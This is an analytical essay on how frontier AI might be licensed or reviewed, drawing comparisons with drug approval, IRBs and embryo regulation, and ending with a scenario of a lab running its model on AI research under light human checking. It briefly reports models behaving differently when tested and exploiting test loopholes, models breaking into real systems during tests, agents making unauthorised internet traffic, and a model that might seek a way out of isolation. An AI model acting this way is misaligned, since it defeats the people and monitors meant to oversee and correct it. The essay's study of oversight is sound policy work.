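Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The next month Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

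Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing a weak law might leave Congress unwilling to pass a strong one. In his view, Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety.

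Most of this criticism seems fair. "Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a technology whose dangers emerge gradually, and the company holds most of the evidence officials would need to show a judge. If evaluators need no licence, developers can also look for a lenient one. A company that drafts the rules for its own review should expect people to suspect capture.

Still, Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had taken two of its models off the market without a public standard, while fighting the company in court over a separate matter. The Center for American Progress, which does not sell AI models, also wants judicial review of any order that restricts a model. A better compromise would let officials halt a model briefly on their own authority, then require them to justify the halt in court.

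### The case against licensing

The industry now opposes licensing, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly called for governments to license powerful models. Opinion in Washington then turned against anything that might slow American developers, and debate moved towards published safety frameworks like those California now requires.

Opponents of licensing object partly to the delay. If a licence takes two months, a leading American company could lose its narrow lead, or a foreign competitor that needs no American licence could benefit. Opponents also fear that only large companies could afford the process, although the current proposals address this fairly well by putting the heaviest duties on a handful of the largest developers. A month's delay is harder to dismiss, but OpenAI's 12-day delay in the summer did it no obvious lasting harm.

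Another objection is that nobody yet knows what a licensing authority should test. The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, because the tests "don't exist yet". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, makes a similar argument in a collection of endorsements published by Capitol Releases. He says AI changes faster than any law, so Congress should create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, rather than try to write perfect rules and freeze them.

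Competition may well produce better tests. But a private verifier can't run a test that doesn't exist either, and competing for developers' fees gives it the same conflict of interest as a commercial IRB. Much depends on whether the regulator withdraws licences from lenient verifiers. METR's review also suggests that a good examiner can find serious weaknesses in a company's case by reading its evidence carefully, even without a perfect test. An authority could start the same way, requiring each developer to show why its model is safe enough and refusing approval if the argument is poor.

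Companies also have good reason to fear a licensing authority that takes orders from the White House. This is a strong argument against a badly designed licence, but a weak one for the present arrangement, in which the government has already restricted models without publishing its criteria. A statute could at least require written reasons and a deadline, and give developers a right of appeal.

| Body or proposal | Who examines, and when | Strongest power over a model | Position in December 2026 |
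|---|---|---|---|
| Federal voluntary review | Government, before release | None under the order, but officials have obtained a delay by request and used export controls to force a withdrawal | In use, with secret terms |
| September accord | Auditors whom each company hires, with no date to finish | Advise | Voluntary; companies must hire by 31 December |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Company directors, before release | Stop | In force |
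| METR's review of Anthropic | An outside non-profit, after the company's own assessment | Advise | Published in October |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, who receive reports at set times and after incidents | See, with fines for violations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office, which will receive reports | See, with fines for violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
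| EU AI Office | The office or its chosen experts, mostly after release | Stop: the Commission can order withdrawal from the EU market | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers, often before release | Advise | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Stop | Revised summary released 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, before release | Stop: no release without approval | Introduced 3 December |
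| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or external use | Stop, and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Stop, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

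## Does the comparison carry over? The argument premise by premise

People who want a licensing authority or a review board for frontier AI often point to biomedicine and leave the rest of the argument unstated. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Researchers do something distinct, such as starting an experiment, that a reviewer can examine before any harm is possible.
2. The reviewer can judge how dangerous it is.
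3. The reviewer has power over whoever would do it.
4. Society can afford the delay.
5. People agree on what to protect, and on a limit that an inspector can check.

If all five premises are about as true of frontier AI as of biomedical research, review should work about as well for AI. That is a modest conclusion, because biomedicine doesn't fully satisfy the premises either. The United States has no national body that licenses private embryo research, and experts still disagree about how to judge the danger of pathogen experiments. The question for each premise is whether it is less true of AI and, if so, whether better-designed review could make up the difference.

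### What drug approval takes for granted

Many proposals for overseeing AI copy drug approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what a regulator like the FDA depends on. Under the FDA's method, which the paper calls approval regulation, a company must test a drug before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale.

The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The company needs approval, so the regulator can dictate how it runs the trials, and the trials give the regulator evidence for its decision. The company also has other drugs in development and earns more from new drugs than old ones, so it wants to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers, who always have another model coming, would presumably feel the same pressure. At present they mostly face the testing without the veto. California, for example, makes them publish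 risk assessments, but no state official can refuse a release because of what an assessment shows.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make the method work for drugs. The product is a particular molecule. The regulator knows which companies are developing one, can see their trials, and knows most of what might go wrong. Selling an unapproved drug is hard to hide, partly because insurers won't pay for it. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles.

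Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to remove bad drugs from the market, but mostly not to review them before sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory in 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports and learn from them. But each of those drug reforms followed a disaster, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst AI risks may leave a situation "from which it is hard to escape."

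Approving a product now and asking for the remaining evidence later is also risky. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

### Where does one experiment end?

An IRB reviews a set protocol, and a scientist who wants to change the procedure has to return to the board. A frontier model doesn't stay fixed. Its developer may use an early version inside the company, train it further, connect it to new software tools and release several updates. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A model approved in March could therefore be much more capable by June without a new training run from scratch.

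Outsiders can change a model too. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that other researchers then trained it on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Anyone who had approved Evo 2 because of the missing data would have relied on a safeguard that others could undo.

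An unreleased model can still endanger people because a thief could copy it, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf endangers nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, before certain later changes, or before a company operates the data centre. This seems the right approach, because reviewers could approve activities and review them again at set points, much as IRBs approve amendments, without having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

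Somebody would still have to define the activities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition of work that makes AI more capable, so that a rule could limit the computing power spent on it. They set three tests: limiting the work should slow progress, companies shouldn't be able to escape the limit by redescribing what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would also restrict safety research, so they prefer a narrower definition that still errs towards including too much. The American government made a similar choice in July with its broad definition of dangerous pathogen research, and microbiologists complained that they couldn't tell what it covered.

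### Compute thresholds and pathogen lists

Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those from later rounds of training. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it can designate smaller models individually.

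Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If he is right, most of those models seem to fall below California's threshold, although the law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above it. Europe's lower threshold probably covers more of them.

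Thresholds like these become looser as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the previous year's computation to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but California's law would no longer cover it. The legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then also cover many weak models built with inefficient methods.

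A list of dangerous pathogens goes out of date in a different way. Smallpox stays dangerous as biologists improve their methods, so it can remain on the list for decades, but the list misses an ordinary microbe that someone has made dangerous. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have a similar problem, because they often screen orders by comparing them with known hazardous sequences. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design a sequence that looks quite different but has the same harmful function.

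Many specialised biology models are also far smaller than frontier models, so a high compute threshold would miss them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. An authority can use a compute threshold to decide whom to look at first, but the threshold is a poor test of what is safe.

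### Can a reviewer recognise the danger?

Toxicologists know how drugs damage the liver and can estimate how often a new drug will do so. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of the harms people have thought of, and there may be others no one has thought of. Developers look for dangers by red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave, but testers tend to try what they can already imagine. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, and did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

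Unlike viruses, models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

Developers used to show that a model was safe by pointing to hard tasks it failed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) says this evidence was disappearing by early 2026 as models passed more of the tests. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the testing group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. A reviewer learns little from that minimum about the most the model can do.

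Reviewers can do better when the danger is well defined. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes experiments in which novices simulate steps towards a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Like a drug trial, these experiments have a control group and a measurable result. But the result depends heavily on the task. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. An authority that had commissioned only one of these studies could have been reassured or alarmed, depending on which one it chose.

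Review has to begin before testing, because testing can itself do harm. In 2026, models from several developers got into real organisations' computer systems during tests.

NIH handled the same difficulty with recombinant DNA by running its riskiest test in a sealed laboratory. AI developers can similarly cut a test off from the internet and have a separate team check the isolation, but a model, unlike bacteria, might search for a way out. Reviewers can probably catch bad tests and weak arguments for safety, but they can't yet certify that a frontier model is safe. If a law requires them to, they will have to either refuse or guess.

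### Does the reviewer's power reach the developer?

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they need large data centres of specialised chips. Carpenter and Ezell think a regulator could detect unreported training through the firms that supply the computing power. Gene editing needs only ordinary equipment, so a regulator could not detect it this way. In this respect, AI looks easier to regulate than much of biology.

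Private money pays for most frontier AI, so a threat to withdraw grants would accomplish little. A licensing statute like Britain's embryo law would solve that problem.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to oversee. A reviewer can examine one before its developer publishes it, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that after publication there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

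Other countries may also decline to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell consider common rules far more important for AI than for drugs, because the harm can spread across borders. They offer the encouraging precedent of European drug regulators, who once had looser standards than the FDA but moved towards the American approach instead of weakening it. But governments may behave differently with AI if they think a lead in it will decide a war.

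Kaplan's disclosure makes enforcement abroad look harder still. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that it was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Another user replied that Kaplan had described most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable could have needed more computing power. That is true, but it may only delay the problem if the next developer can match those models with less.

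Computing power is still worth monitoring. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and even if the final training run needs little of it, finding out how to do that run takes many experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the share used to make models more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

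### How long can a review take?

In biomedicine, approval has taken about three weeks at a commercial IRB and 18 weeks at a research institution's own board. Kathy Niakan's gene-editing licence took four months, and approval for the cow-egg projects took 14 months.

AI companies release models faster than that. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview followed on 7 April, 61 days later. An 18-week review of Opus 4.6 would have ended in June, two months after Mythos Preview came out. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on an index that combines many benchmarks, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

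Critics of IRBs count the deaths caused by delay, and delaying a new model could cause deaths too if the model would help doctors or speed up the search for drugs. But people waiting for a model can use the previous one, whereas patients waiting for the first treatment for a disease may have nothing. A delay of a few weeks therefore deprives people only of the new model's improvements over the old one during that time. A company loses more if its rivals don't have to wait, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all of them.

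Much of the review could also happen while the developer is still working. The FDA sees drug trial results at about the same time as the company, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that the experiments cost far more than the agency's final decision. Evaluators inside an AI company could follow training in the same way and have few questions left when it ended.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't prescribe a ratio between the two. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A 30-day review that began in mid-May could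 have ended before anyone understood that significance.

A delay of weeks seems tolerable, then, and with a handful of developers to review, that may be long enough to find an obvious problem. But if reviewers need years to understand a model, no schedule that companies would accept will help.

### Looking for a line like day 14

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI model should not help someone start a pandemic or break into a hospital's computers. That is more agreement than Mary Warnock had about embryos. People mostly disagree about how likely such harms are and how much progress to give up to prevent them. A fixed limit could let them set those disputes aside, as the 14-day rule did with disputes about embryos.

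In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. If a model gives probability *p* to the word fragment that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over a large body of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better one might have a perplexity of 6.

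Loss has an advantage over counting operations because it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks it is "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason. But Kaplan notes that the loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

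A company could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text and so could stay within the limit. Figures are also hard to compare between companies, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit as one measure among several.

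Developers have written other limits themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. These limits are much closer to what the public cares about, but an inspector can't check them by counting. There is no general scale to use instead, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. The lack of such units will be a problem for officials if the SAFE AI Act passes, because the Act would let them limit how fast capabilities grow.

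So far, the AI limits that are easy to check are not the ones that track the danger. The best arrangement may be to use a crude count to decide which companies an authority must examine, then rely on expert judgement about what those companies are doing. Warnock's rule needed only a count because human embryos develop at much the same speed every year.

### Which older technology does AI resemble?

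Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the right model for governing AI depends on what kind develops. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. The nuclear controls worked better than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

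AI that poses little risk could have light rules like the internet's. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, Vermeer suggests something like the governance of genetic engineering. He is wary of the encryption model. Information is much harder to control than physical things, and when the American government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, the software spread anyway and the government eventually relaxed the rules.

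The same AI model could pass through several of these categories. While only a few companies have the chips to train it, nuclear-style monitoring could work. Once better methods make an equally capable model cheap to train, control would depend on many more laboratories following shared rules, as in genetic engineering. If someone publishes the weights, governments would be in much the same position as they were with encryption. Biomedical review is therefore most useful in the middle stage, and the strictest controls have to come before that stage.

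### Giving someone the power to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the debate has concentrated on machines and neglected the people meant to control them. They ask who inside a company can stop a project, who outside can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer has to include a named person, a date, a number, and a stopping power that somebody has used or tested. For example, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the company would also have to say whether the committee had ever done so.

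One proposal would put a supervisor inside each company, as in banking. A common fund would pay the supervisors, so no company could cut off its own supervisor's funding. Everyone would know the steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor could forbid certain actions, such as letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Such supervision can still fail. Switzerland's bank regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had strong powers, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

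The paper's immediate request is much smaller. Companies should publish who holds each power, which they could do next week without waiting for their rivals. To show that a single rule can grow into a larger safeguard, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and found that almost all began that way. But people forget the rules that never grew, so we can learn little from the list about how likely a rule is to grow. Three of the authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

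In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want universities, funders and other institutions to have a formal veto over research that seems likely to serve military or abusive purposes. Particular dangers, such as surveillance of marginalised groups, would trigger the veto, and the process would include appeals and protection from retaliation. People from affected communities would vote alongside experts.

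The paper supports this with a simple model. If responsibility is spread over *n* people, and each link between them holds with probability *α*, the enforceable share is *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*. With six people and *α* = 0.95, that is about 13%. Elsewhere in the model, rivals choose how much restraint to show on a scale from 0 to 1, and with the paper's default values they settle at 0.15. A veto raises the first figure to 100% and the second to whatever level the rule requires. The model assumes both improvements, so it explains why someone might want a veto but provides no evidence that one would work.

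Sahoo and colleagues also say that IRBs have demonstrably reduced harm, although nobody has measured this. A binding veto would have helped the Zurich committee with the Reddit experiment, but not Cornell's board, which had no jurisdiction over the Facebook study. The proposed veto also would not cover research itself, only its transfer and deployment.

### Three months with little human checking

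Suppose an American laboratory wants its newest model to do AI research for three months. Thousands of copies will propose experiments, write the code, run it and use the results to train a successor. Two employees will read a weekly summary. The laboratory is using its own money and data centre, and has no plans to release anything until the work is finished.

| Mechanism | Who would look | What they would ask | Could they stop it? | What would escape |
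|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Nobody, as there are no human subjects | Nothing | No | The whole project |
| HFEA-style licence | A national committee and its inspectors | Does the research need this model and so little checking? | Yes: it would be a crime without a licence | Work abroad, falsified logs, methods outside the legal definition |
| RAC-style committee | Experts, many of them from the field | How will the laboratory contain the model? | Only through a funder, and there isn't one | Any laboratory that ignores the advice |
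| 2026 gain-of-function policy | Nobody, as the work involves no biological agent | Nothing | No | The whole project |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, then officials | Is the successor safe to release? | They could stop the release | The three months of research |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Is the model safe to use internally, and are people supervising it enough? | Yes, through oversight rules or an emergency order | Work done before the rules start, and foreign laboratories |

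Even federal funding wouldn't bring the project before an IRB. If the laboratory added a survey of its own staff, the board could review only the survey.

An HFEA-style authority would be much better placed. It could ask whether a weaker model would do, as the HFEA asks whether a scientist needs human embryos. It could also set a numerical limit, such as forbidding the model to work for more than 48 hours before a named person approves the next step. An inspector could check the log for compliance, though that person might approve every step within seconds, without reviewing the work. If the authority took as long to decide as the HFEA's committee took over Niakan's application, the decision would take longer than the work itself.

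A committee like the RAC would probably have the best technical ideas. Its members might ask for a sealed network or a model without hacking skills, much as the original committee let scientists use less secure laboratories if their bacteria were weaker. They might also ask for a closely watched one-week trial first. The AI laboratory could refuse, unless it feared, as the early genetic engineering companies did, that Congress would otherwise pass a law.

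The gain-of-function policy doesn't apply, but its 24-hour rule for reporting dangerous surprises would be worth copying, though it only works if somebody is watching for them. In this project, the two employees might not learn of a surprise until the next weekly summary, by which time the model could have run hundreds more experiments.

By the time MONITOR required anyone to approve a release, the successor would exist and might already be helping to design another model. Refusing approval would protect the public from a bad product but wouldn't undo anything that had gone wrong during the research.

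Of these, only the SAFE AI Act was written with such a project in mind. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Under it, officials could tell the laboratory that two people reading a weekly summary were not enough. They wouldn't have to predict what the model would discover, which nobody can do.

Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, six times as long as the project takes. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders much sooner, but would have to know about the project, and the evaluators who could report it might not have arrived yet. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks might not help either, because the first one to cover this project could reach the state after the model had finished.
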